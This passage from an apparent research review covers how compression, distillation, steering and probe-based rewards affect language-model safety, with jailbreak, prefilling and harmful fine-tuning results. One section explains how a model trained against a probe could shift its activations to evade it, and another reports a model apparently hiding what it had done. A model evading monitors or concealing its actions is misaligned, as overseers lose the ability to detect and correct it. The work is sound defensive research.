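The evidence on refusals is just as mixed, and it comes mostly from models with ordinary safety training. According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), earlier studies mostly agree that training a model at low precision weakens safety, but disagree about whether rounding a finished model does.

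*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) offers a reason for the disagreement, which is that the effect differs between models. Quantizing Qwen2.5-3B to 4 bits raised the rate at which it continued a harmful answer begun by someone else from 18.0% to 24.2%. Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts at 4 bits (34.8%, down from 45.0%), but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. A third model showed no significant change.

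Kaya then replaced the rounding error with random errors of the same size, and the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error tended to reverse the effect. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, and two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave differently. In Llama, applying half the real error cut compliance by 5.8 points but hardly changed the probabilities the model gave to ordinary text, so a standard quality check would probably have missed the drop.

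Pruning deletes weights, usually the smallest ones. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of compression to six chat models and sent each version 100 harmful prompts. It reports how many prompts changed category and how many of those changes were lost refusals, so the rest must be gained refusals.

| Model | 4-bit: lost | 4-bit: gained | 20% pruned: lost | 20% pruned: gained |
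|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 34 | 46 | 44 | 40 |

Li and colleagues conclude that compression systematically degrades safety, but their counts show little net change. Their keyword detector also counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal" as a refusal. The lost refusals still matter to a developer who promised that the model would refuse those requests.

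Compression can also improve safety if the developer designs it to. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removes weights associated with unsafe behaviour, which raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, put an activation loss into the quantization step itself. They train a linear probe on the safe model to separate harmful from harmless prompts. When they later quantize a fine-tuned version, they choose the rounding settings to minimise

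log(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

on harmful prompts, where h is the quantized activation and w and b belong to the probe. On harmless prompts, they keep the layer's output close to the original. Positive scores are on the harmful side of the probe. A harmful prompt that scores −1, on the harmless side, has a loss of 1.31, while one that scores 2 has a loss of 0.13, so the settings push harmful activations away from the harmless ones. For Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on data that was 20% malicious, 8-bit storage with this loss cut the harmful score from 51.0% to 11.0%, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. This makes compression a possible place to repair safety after fine-tuning, at least for a company that controls the deployed model.

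Merging models can dilute a safety edit. If a developer averages the weights of five specialist models and only one has the edit, the merged weights contain a fifth of it. If the developer makes the edit before training the specialists, all five start with it and the average can keep most of it. In both cases, the merged model's behaviour remains uncertain, because the steering experiments showed that changes in weights and behaviour do not always correspond.

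### Checks to repeat after each stage

Li and colleagues recommend testing a model after every transformation, then accepting the change, adjusting it or going back. For a model with an added safety method, the developer should do the following each time:

1. Keep the previous version and give both versions the same prompts, counting changes in each direction. In Kaya's test of Llama on 400 jailbreaks, 54 answers went from compliance to non-compliance and 13 went the other way, for a net fall of 41/400, or 10.3%. A split of 34 and 33 would have meant the same number of changes but almost no shift in the rate.
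2. Measure how much the answers vary without a meaningful change to the model, for example by comparing it with an 8-bit copy. In Kaya's models, such copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prefilled prompts while barely moving the overall rate.
3. Repeat the attacks that the method was meant to stop, including prefilling, along with harmless requests that look suspicious. A lower attack success rate may only mean that the model refuses more.
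4. For unlearning, ask open questions as well as multiple-choice ones, and repeat a controlled relearning test. Include material that the model should have kept.
5. After inoculation, restore the training prompt and try related cues, because later training may have changed which prompts trigger the unwanted behaviour.
6. If a monitor reads the model's activations, test it again on the new version and retrain it if necessary. Use the activations to investigate a change in behaviour, but don't accept an intact direction or weight edit as a substitute for testing the behaviour.
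7. Run the final tests on the exact file and software that users will get. A result for one 4-bit format doesn't carry over to another.

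## Can the effect be passed on as data, a teacher model or a reward?

A developer with full access to its own model could apply an internals-based method to it, then give other developers something easier to use than the method's training code. It could share text written by the treated model for ordinary SFT. It could offer the treated model as a teacher, which supplies a probability for every possible next token while another model trains. Or it could offer an RL reward calculated from a model's activations. Any of these may lose part of the effect, because the recipient's model learns only from words, probabilities or scores.

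### A fresh student for an unlearned teacher

The clearest success is in unlearning. Lee and colleagues had shown that a student with random starting weights could learn English from an "oracle" teacher without becoming quick to relearn Korean. But that teacher had never seen Korean, and a developer who wants to repair an existing model has no such teacher. The team therefore replaced it with models that had learned Korean and then gone through unlearning. They used three unlearning methods: gradient difference, the method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible, and RMU, which is the only internals-based one. The procedure was as follows:

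1. Apply the unlearning method to the trained model. This step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.
2. Create a student of the same design with random weights.
3. Run both models on the original pretraining text, without labels, and train the student to match the teacher's token probabilities.

The students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers did, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained only on filtered data. The same held when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division, although the RMU teacher's student improved less. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because a student can only be as good as its teacher, and the RMU teacher had a poor balance between keeping wanted skills and removing unwanted ones.

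Starting the student from random weights matters because unlearning mostly hides a skill and leaves what the model needs for it in the weights, while distillation passes on only what appears in the teacher's outputs. The student therefore doesn't inherit the teacher's hidden knowledge of Korean. If it started from the old weights, it would already have that knowledge, and matching the teacher's outputs doesn't require removing it.

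Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model instead of replacing it, and then repaired it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's starting weights to

θ_student = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. Most of the damage here comes from shrinking the weight, and in the experiments α mattered much more than β.

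A larger α made the student more robust but made the repair take longer. At α = 0.6, the student needed about 35% of the pretraining text in the language experiment and about 20% in the arithmetic one. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation.

Those models had only 100 to 300 million parameters. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, with hazardous biology and cybersecurity as the knowledge to remove. They could afford to distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the model's original training text, and this was too little to repair heavy damage:

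| Share of the old model discarded (α) | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25%, the level of guessing |

At α = 0.25, UNDO made RMU more resistant to relearning, but the model also lost general knowledge, so the overall trade-off was about the same as with rival methods. An unlearned teacher is therefore a good way to pass on the effect for a developer who already plans to distil a new model, as many do to get a smaller and cheaper one, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to patch a finished model.

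### Moving safety into a finished model

For refusals, the student has to gain a behaviour instead of losing a skill. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a finished model can learn refusals that survive later fine-tuning. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, got its safety from pretraining data in which its developers had rewritten unsafe web pages as safer explanations, refusal dialogues and educational articles. Because no internals-based method was involved, the experiment shows how well a teacher model can pass on refusals, but not whether it can pass on the effects of circuit breaking or LAT.

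The main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same design with ordinary pretraining. On-policy distillation minimised the KL divergence D(student‖teacher) over the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position of its own responses. This loss had a weight of 0.7, and ordinary SFT on instructions and safety examples had the remaining 0.3.

The team then fine-tuned every model on grade-school mathematics. The ASR below is an average over four sets of harmful requests. General ability is the average accuracy on four benchmarks before that fine-tuning.

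| Model | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher, with safety post-training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| Student, safety post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Student, on-policy, ordinary post-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |
| Student, off-policy, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Student, on-policy, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |

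All the students looked safe before the mathematics training, but only the last one stayed fairly safe after it. It also did not share the teacher's poor general ability. Changing either the teacher or the on-policy training removed the benefit.

Off-policy training probably did worse because a safe teacher rarely begins a harmful answer, so its responses rarely show what to do after such a beginning. In on-policy training, when the student writes "Sure, here are", the teacher can make it more likely to change course at the next token. Qi and colleagues' safety recovery examples also train a model to change course after a harmful beginning, but someone has to write them in advance.

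On-policy and off-policy training differed in the direction of the KL divergence as well as in who wrote the text. The off-policy student still received the teacher's probabilities. Shang and colleagues didn't test training on the teacher's text alone, which would have carried less information.

Other work gives reasons to be cautious about plain text. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on the responses of o1-mini, an OpenAI model that only 3.1% of the test jailbreaks broke, and the students became less safe. Distilling on harmless data can also make students less safe. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), distilling on ordinary instructions raised the ASR of all three students on most benchmarks, in one case by about 35 percentage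 points. The size of the increase depended on whether training used the chat template.

### Students from other model families

A teacher model is more useful for passing on the effect if it can train other developers' models, but these usually have different tokenizers. In Shang and colleagues' example, the teacher's tokenizer keeps "ammonium" as one token, while the Llama student's splits it into "ammon" and "ium". If training compares the two sequences position by position, every later token is matched with the wrong one. The team instead grouped the tokens that cover the same stretch of text and multiplied the probabilities within each group. If the student gives "ammon" a probability of 0.5 and then "ium" 0.8, its probability for the whole word is 0.4, which can be compared with the teacher's.

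| Student | ASR after fine-tuning, safety post-training only | Distilled, tokens compared by position | Distilled, tokens grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.74% | 23.58% | 11.57% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.66% | – | 11.86% |

Safety therefore passed from a small teacher to a student almost five times its size, though less completely than within one model family. On JailbreakBench, one of the four benchmarks, the distilled 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the one with only post-training (18% against 15%).

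The SmolLM2 student's advantage shrank when Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data in the later fine-tuning with harmful answers. On a separate set of harmful questions, the student's attack success rate was 21.4% with no harmful data, compared with 38.4% for post-training alone. With 10% harmful data, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% upwards the two models were about equally unsafe. The teacher's rate was still 23.2% with 20% harmful data, so the student had acquired the teacher's behaviour without most of its resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

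The same limit may apply to unlearning. Shang and colleagues also used a model from *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained without hazardous biology, to teach Zephyr-7B, which already knew the material. Fine-tuning the student on mathematics then raised its accuracy on hazardous biology only from 31.3% to 32.0%, compared with a rise from 28.1% to 36.3% for a version treated with RMU. But the student kept its old weights, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a direct relearning attack, which the experiment didn't include, would quickly bring the knowledge back.

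### Steered teachers

Of the internals-based methods, steering takes the least work to turn into a teacher, because it needs no training. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) used 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a refusal direction in a model. They added it to the residual stream of a frozen copy, which then refused almost everything, including harmless requests. They then trained the original model with this copy as the teacher, using the original model's own responses to 100 harmful prompts.

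To keep the student from refusing everything as well, the team limited what it could learn. They counted which tokens the steering made more likely across many refusals and kept the 50 with the most votes, such as "illegal" and "harmful". The loss covers only this set S:

Σ over v in S of p_student(v) · log [p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)]

The table gives average ASRs over seven sets of harmful prompts and average scores on five tests of general ability.

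| Model | ASR, original | ASR, steered teacher | ASR, student | General ability, original | General ability, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.07% | 0.91% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 0.00% | 1.48% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 0.00% | 4.06% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 0.00% | 3.54% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

The Qwen students picked up about 70% of their teachers' improvement, but the Llama students picked up only 23% and 6%. The learning rate was ten times lower for Llama, which may explain part of the difference. The original models already refused most of these prompts, so there was little room to improve. The main experiments show that distillation can pass on at least some of a steered model's refusals, but not that these refusals are robust, because they include neither an attack designed against the trained model nor any later fine-tuning.

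Steering also works as a teaching signal outside safety. In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) built a steering direction by contrasting a model's quick, correct solutions with its other attempts at the same maths problems. Training with a frozen, steered copy of the model as the teacher raised an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average accuracy on four competition benchmarks from 67.6% to 71.9%. An unsteered teacher given the reference solution raised it to 69.0%. The unsteered teacher's signal weakened towards the end of long responses, while the steered teacher's stayed more stable. That stability could be useful for the long reasoning of current models, though nobody has shown it for refusals.

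In both studies, the teacher was a copy of the student. A recipient with a different model would have to find the direction in that model's activations, which requires the kind of access the package is supposed to make unnecessary. Training a student from another model family on a steered teacher's outputs would avoid this, but neither study tried it.

### What text can carry between unlike models

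Text from a model can carry traits that no reader would notice in it. In subliminal learning, the best-known example, a teacher model with a trait such as a strong preference for cats generates only sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers develops the same trait. If this worked between any two models, a developer could pass on almost any alignment training through harmless-looking text.

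This transfer works mainly when the student starts from the same model as the teacher, or a very similar one. As a toy example, suppose the score a model gives to the number 7 is a + 0.5b, where a and b are weights and b also controls the model's preference for cats. Training raises the teacher's b by 1, so its score for 7 rises by 0.5. A student with the original weights is then trained to match that score. With a squared-error loss of ½(difference)² and a learning rate of 0.4, one step raises a by 0.2 and b by 0.1. This slightly strengthens the student's preference for cats, although it trained only on numbers. In a model from another family, the score might be a − 0.5b. Training that model to raise its score by the same 0.5 would lower b by 0.1 in one step, weakening its preference for cats.

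Even between similar models, the effect is inconsistent, so a developer could hardly rely on it to make a model safe. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) finds that it is strongest at intermediate LoRA sizes and disappears with full fine-tuning. It also depends on the context. A student trained with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" didn't show the trait without that prompt.

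Text with more meaning in it can carry the effect between model families. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) is the most direct test so far of text from a model treated with an internals-based method. Tang and Yen used a variant of LAT and 22 short scenarios to train two versions of Qwen3-32B, one to accept a risk of harming people in order to reach a goal and the other to avoid it. In each case, the adversary pushed the activations the opposite way. On ManagerBench, which tests such choices, the original model avoided harm in 50.6% of cases, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%.

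Both versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They fine-tuned three smaller student models, two of them from other model families, on these answers. In a separate experiment, the students wrote their own answers and the teachers supplied only token scores. The table shows how often two of the students avoided harm.

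| Student and package | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, text | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B, text | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, token scores | 28.4% | 35.8% | 7.4 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B, token scores | 33.4% | 42.5% | 9.1 points |

Text and token scores both passed on the disposition. Text had the larger effect, but the two experiments used different questions, so they don't show that text works better. With token scores, the harm-avoiding teacher helped only a little. Students of the untreated Qwen3-32B avoided harm 35.5% and 39.5% of the time, only 0.3 and 3.0 points less than students of the harm-avoiding teacher. Most of the difference in those rows therefore comes from the teacher that made its students worse.

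The transfer also depended on the pair of models. When Tang and Yen repeated the text experiment with teachers based on a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and the Granite students hardly differed. On two refusal benchmarks, the students showed no consistent pattern with either family of teachers. The LAT variant hadn't significantly changed the teachers' own refusal rates, so this result isn't evidence that refusals fail to transfer.

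Part of the signal was in the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Many were ordinary words such as "how" and "hold". Leaving these positions out of the loss cut the difference between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points, while leaving out the same number of random positions didn't reduce it. The effect also survived when another model rewrote the answers. A recipient therefore can't judge this kind of data by reading it and needs to know which model wrote it. Later safety training with preference optimization made the students of the harm-accepting teacher more careful, but they still avoided harm less often than students of the untreated teacher after the same training.

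### Rewards read from activations

A reward is the easiest of the three to add to a modern training run, since developers already use RL with many kinds of graders. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a reward built to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B. A model's activations often indicate that a claim is doubtful even when the model states it confidently, and reading them with a probe costs much less than having a fact-checker verify the claim.

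The team first had Gemma answer factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, marked which claims were false, and the team trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. In the RL stage:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in a response, and another estimates whether each one is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the program asks the model to keep it, retract it or correct it.
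3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the retraction or correction, and a further probe scores the copy's activations.
4. The program multiplies this score by ratings for clarity and relevance to get the reward. For example, a probe score of 0.8 with ratings of 0.9 and 1 gives 0.72.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, compared with about $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. The trained model accounted for 10 of those points by making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of the response more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The untrained Gemma with the same probes and inserted corrections achieved roughly half of the full reduction. The trained model made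 as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't just become vaguer. Its benchmark scores hardly changed, apart from a fall in MMLU from 69.2% to 67.2%.

A recipient that uses only the trained model therefore gets the 10% reduction. To get the rest, it has to run the probes on every response, which requires access to activations. The reward, however, is simple to share with other developers, who send text and get back a number without accessing their own model's activations. Prasad and colleagues say the model behind the probes can differ from the one in training, but in their experiment both were Gemma.

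### Does training on a probe spoil it?

Many researchers object to using probes as training signals because a model may learn to evade them. Suppose a probe flags activations whose first number is above 1, and a model has activations of (2, 3) when it is making things up. RL that penalises flagged responses could train the model to stop making things up. It could also shift those activations to (0, 3), with later layers relying on the second number, so that the model keeps making things up and the developer can no longer use the probe to detect it.

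In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire accepts that simple versions of using a probe as a reward fail because the model learns to hide from the probe. It therefore runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The reward then doesn't depend on the activations of the model in training, so the model can't increase its reward by changing them to hide from the probe. Goodfire reports that this kept working over billions of tokens of RL. It also suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and reserving another for testing.

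The hallucination experiment offers some support. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations and found that the probes picked out good corrections as well as they did on the frozen copy. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work for a wider audience, concludes that changing its behaviour was far easier for the model than changing its representations.

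The frozen copy prevents only one way of cheating. The model can still learn to write text that the probe misjudges, and Prasad and colleagues say that this might happen with more training. Their evaluation would miss some such cases because it used the same Gemini system that had labelled the probes' training data, although they also checked results by hand. The method suits hallucinations because a false claim is visible in the text. A frozen copy processing a deceptive answer receives only the words, so it may not detect an intention that exists only in the other model's activations. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether rewards of this kind could train a model to be honest about its aims.

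### The experiment that is missing

Researchers have now tried passing on the effect as data, through a teacher model and as a reward, in each case with some method that works on activations. Text and token scores from models trained with a LAT variant passed on a disposition, and probes supplied a usable reward. A steered teacher passed on some of its refusals, and an RMU teacher passed on durable unlearning to a fresh student. None of these tests measured resistance to jailbreaks designed to defeat the model, which is the main thing circuit breaking and LAT are meant to provide.

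No published experiment appears to have used a model treated with representation rerouting as a teacher and then attacked the student. Such an experiment would need two teachers from the same base model, one with rerouting and one with ordinary refusal training on the same prompts. Each teacher would train one student from its own model family and one from another, once through text and once on-policy. Researchers would then attack all the students with prefilling, GCG and embedding attacks, fine-tune them on harmless data and attack them again. For comparison, Shang and colleagues found that an ordinary post-trained teacher added no durability, while a safety-pretrained one added a good deal.

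A rerouted teacher may well be closer to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia was enough to undo circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' models, so the teacher may have little resistance to fine-tuning to pass on. A rerouted model also tends to produce meaningless text after a harmful opening. An on-policy student could learn to do the same, which might stop prefilling attacks. But its training would reward only the garbled output, which the student could produce while its activations still represented the harmful answer.

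## What does it cost to put such a method into another developer's training run?

A developer can use text, token probabilities or scores from a model that has already had the method applied, without running the method's own code. To get the full method, it has to run that code in its own training system. This requires code changes, more memory, extra passes through the model, tuning and testing, and it brings side effects and risk to the training run. For a short safety step, the extra passes are among the smallest of these burdens.

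### Fitting the method to a large training system

A model with 100 billion parameters is too big to train on one chip, so developers spread it over many. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* describes four ways to split the training. Data parallelism gives each group of chips different text, tensor parallelism splits single layers between chips, pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and expert parallelism distributes the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Developers can add training examples without changing the code that does this splitting, but a loss computed on the model's activations may have to work with all four methods.

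Suppose chip A holds the first number of every activation vector and chip B holds the second. The rerouting loss for (3, 4) and (4, 3) should be 0.96. If each chip calculates a cosine from its own number, both get 1, because the numbers have the same sign. Once training has turned the second vector to (4, −3), the loss should be 0, but chip A still gets 1. The run wouldn't crash, so the developer might not notice the wrong target. To get the right loss, the chips have to add up their parts of the dot product and the lengths before calculating the cosine, which takes extra communication at every step.

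Pipeline parallelism also causes trouble, because the chips that hold the last layer normally compute the loss, but rerouting also needs a gradient that starts at layer 10. Many systems save memory by discarding activations and recalculating them during the backward pass. Code for steering or latent adversarial training (LAT) then has to add exactly the same perturbation during the recalculation, or the gradients will be wrong.

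On a single machine, the change can be small. Hugging Face's *Trainer features*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source library, shows how to replace the output loss by writing one function. Changing the forward pass means overriding a method in the training program. Code that works on an 8-billion-parameter model may need a lot of rewriting for a model spread over thousands of chips.

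A frozen reference model also takes up memory. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of a 100-billion-parameter model needs 200 gigabytes. The model in training needs about 1.6 terabytes, assuming 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer, so the reference adds an eighth. Developers who use a KL penalty in RL often run such a copy already. Those who train with LoRA can switch off the adapters to recover the reference model. Developers can also compute the reference activations once and store them. For two layers, vectors of 10,000 numbers and 100 million tokens, this takes 4 terabytes of disk space, and the activations have to be recomputed for every new starting model.

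Each new model also needs its own settings. Trying three choices of layers, three strengths and two learning rates takes 18 runs. One Qwen model trained with RepBend refused every harmless prompt, which suggests that skipping these runs is risky.

Even a well-tuned method can interfere with a model's other requirements. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in December 2025 that a single set of Gemini weights has to satisfy perhaps 100 requirements, from following instructions to speaking many languages. A safety change can affect the others unexpectedly, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. When a safety problem appears after release, the company mostly adjusts filters outside the model, because the weights are the hardest part to change.

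### One safety step, delivered three ways

Suppose a developer wants to add a safety step to a finished model as examples, as an activation loss with a frozen reference, or as adversarial training with several inner steps. The estimate below assumes that:

- The model has 100 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token and trains all of them.
- The step uses 100 million tokens once, half of them safety text and half ordinary text.
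- The reference is a frozen copy of the model and reads both halves.
- The adversary takes eight steps on each safety batch before the weights change, and its perturbation enters near the first layer.
- A chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent.

JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives about 2 operations per parameter per token for a forward pass and 4 for a backward pass. Half of the backward pass computes gradients for the weights and half computes gradients for the activations. The adversary changes only activations, so it can skip the weight gradients, and its backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass.

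The table counts the passes for one safety batch and one ordinary batch of equal size.

| | Examples | Activation loss | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes, model in training | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Full backward passes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Forward passes, frozen reference | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Adversary's forward passes | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Adversary's backward passes | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total cost in units | 6 | 8 | 22 |
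| Cost relative to examples | 1 | 1.33 | 3.67 |
| GPU-hours for the whole step | 42 | 56 | 153 |
| Rent for the whole step | $83 | $111 | $306 |

Small choices can change how the methods rank by compute. If the activation loss uses nothing beyond layer 20 of 32, both copies of the model can stop there, which cuts the compute from 8 units to 5, less than training on examples takes. If an adversary takes 16 steps but serves four weight updates, each update takes 14 units, or 2.3 times as much as training on examples. Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT takes nine times as much as training on examples.

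All three costs are tiny compared with that of pretraining. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.25 million GPU-hours, or $12.5 million. A method that increases compute by 1% throughout pretraining would add 62,500 GPU-hours, about 400 times as much as the whole adversarial step takes. Running a frozen reference model on every pretraining token would add a third, or about $4.2 million. A method that multiplies compute by a large factor also becomes expensive if it has to stay on throughout a long RL run.

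Data-only methods can also take a lot of computation, because a filter's computation depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used 0.83% of the computation for training a 6.9-billion-parameter model. At the same computation per token, filtering 15 trillion tokens would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, 23 times as many as the adversarial step.

The timing of a method also determines how much a mistake costs. If a bug ruins the safety step, the developer reloads the saved model and loses at most 153 GPU-hours. If a faulty gradient mask goes unnoticed for three days of a 90-day pretraining run, repeating the work takes about 208,000 GPU-hours, or $417,000. If the chance of such a bug is 5%, the expected loss is about $21,000, not counting the launch delay.

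Testing a model can cost more than training it. Suppose the GCG attack tries 512 strings of 100 tokens in each of 500 rounds, for each of 400 harmful requests. This takes about 1,420 GPU-hours, nine times as many as the adversarial training. If the developer makes 18 trial runs and tests every one this way, the total is about $52,700 for training on examples and $56,700 for adversarial training, a difference of only 8%. Testing only the best of the 18 would cut the totals to about $4,300 and $8,300. These figures exclude engineers' pay, which could easily exceed them if the code takes months to adapt.

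### Getting a laboratory to adopt it

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Shah says that datasets, metrics, evaluations and monitors are the easiest kinds of outside work to use, and that they are fairly easy to adopt. He says a system that reads a model's internals and also changes the software around the model is much harder to adopt, because it involves so many teams. An activation loss would probably be hard to adopt for the same reason, since a safety team would have to change training code that other teams rely on.

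Shah would find a dataset fairly compelling if it improved one important metric without harming three others that it might plausibly have harmed. He advises researchers to contact someone at the company before they start, and to report how much computation, delay and complexity their solution adds. He also wants them to make a serious attempt with the simplest method first. Papers often compare a new method with a poorly tuned baseline, which makes the new method look better than it is.

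Outsiders can't easily estimate these costs because they can't see the training system. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a partly speculative essay from 2025, collects accounts from current and former staff suggesting that leading laboratories keep some safety research internal. Likely reasons include the time it takes to write a paper and the commercial concern that a safety technique can also make a competitor's model more useful. The essay cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lets companies share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but its March 2025 agreement doesn't appear to cover ways of fixing them.

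Established processes are also hard to change. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* examines this for model specs, the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave. Many teams have to agree to a new version, and the company may have built its training around the old one. Billions of conversations have already revealed the old version's faults, and the people who wrote it are attached to it. Developers are probably just as cautious about changing training code, since a recipe with known faults can look safer than a better one whose faults nobody has found yet.

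Cost doesn't explain every decision. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* notes that staff at AI companies often complain about impractical suggestions, and it advises researchers to consider how much safety a technique provides for its cost. But a company under pressure from regulators, the public or its own employees may choose measures that those groups can understand and verify, even if other measures would reduce the risk at lower cost.

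Work on internals can spread quickly when it doesn't require changing the training run. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, a 2026 essay, gives an example. Outside researchers published a way to translate activations into words in December 2025, and within months Anthropic was using a tool based on it to audit Claude Mythos. The tool found signs that the model was hiding what it had done, though the model's written reasoning did not mention this. Anthropic could use the tool on a finished model, so nobody had to risk a training run to try it.

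### What outsiders can change today

Researchers outside the laboratories have several ways to test a method, and each allows a different level of access.

| Route | What the researcher can change | Methods that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning with data or graders | Examples and rewards | Refusal training, inoculation prompting |
| Services with custom losses | Also the loss on token probabilities | The loss that protects the first tokens, distillation |
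| Open weights | Anything after pretraining | Rerouting, LAT, steering, attention gates |
| Work with a laboratory | Whatever the laboratory allows | Possibly gradient routing in pretraining |

OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, customers have had access only if they had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, no customer will be able to start a new job. In May 2026, Microsoft offered RL fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini to customers generally and of GPT-5 in a private preview. Customers supply training data, validation data and a grader.

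Tinker's custom losses work only on log-probabilities, which rules out rerouting and LAT. Fireworks AI offers a similar service that uses Tinker's software and has the same limit. According to Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, Tinker users typically train LoRA adapters. They can adjust AdamW's settings but cannot replace the optimizer. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a step with a custom loss can take up to three times as long as a normal one.

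A custom loss on Tinker can cover several candidate tokens at each position. In principle, this is enough to implement SafeSteer's loss on 50 refusal-related tokens, but the researcher would have to run the steered teacher outside Tinker.

With open weights, researchers can change the activations directly. Thinking Machines released its Inkling model in July 2026, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) gives its size as 1 trillion parameters. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the full weights can be downloaded and that customers can fine-tune the model on Tinker. A researcher could therefore test a custom output loss on Tinker and an activation loss on the downloaded weights of the same model.

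Training all of Inkling's weights would take 16 terabytes of memory for the weights, gradients and optimizer, at 16 bytes per parameter. That is the total memory of 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Downloaded weights also don't come with another company's training pipeline, so a researcher can test a safety step but not how it would interact with that company's data and later training.

Fellowships bring outside researchers closer to the laboratories, but fellows can do the work these programmes support without changing a production run. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship for external researchers that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects fellows to produce work such as papers, benchmarks or datasets. Anthropic's similar programme provides funding,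 mentoring and computing power, usually for public research.

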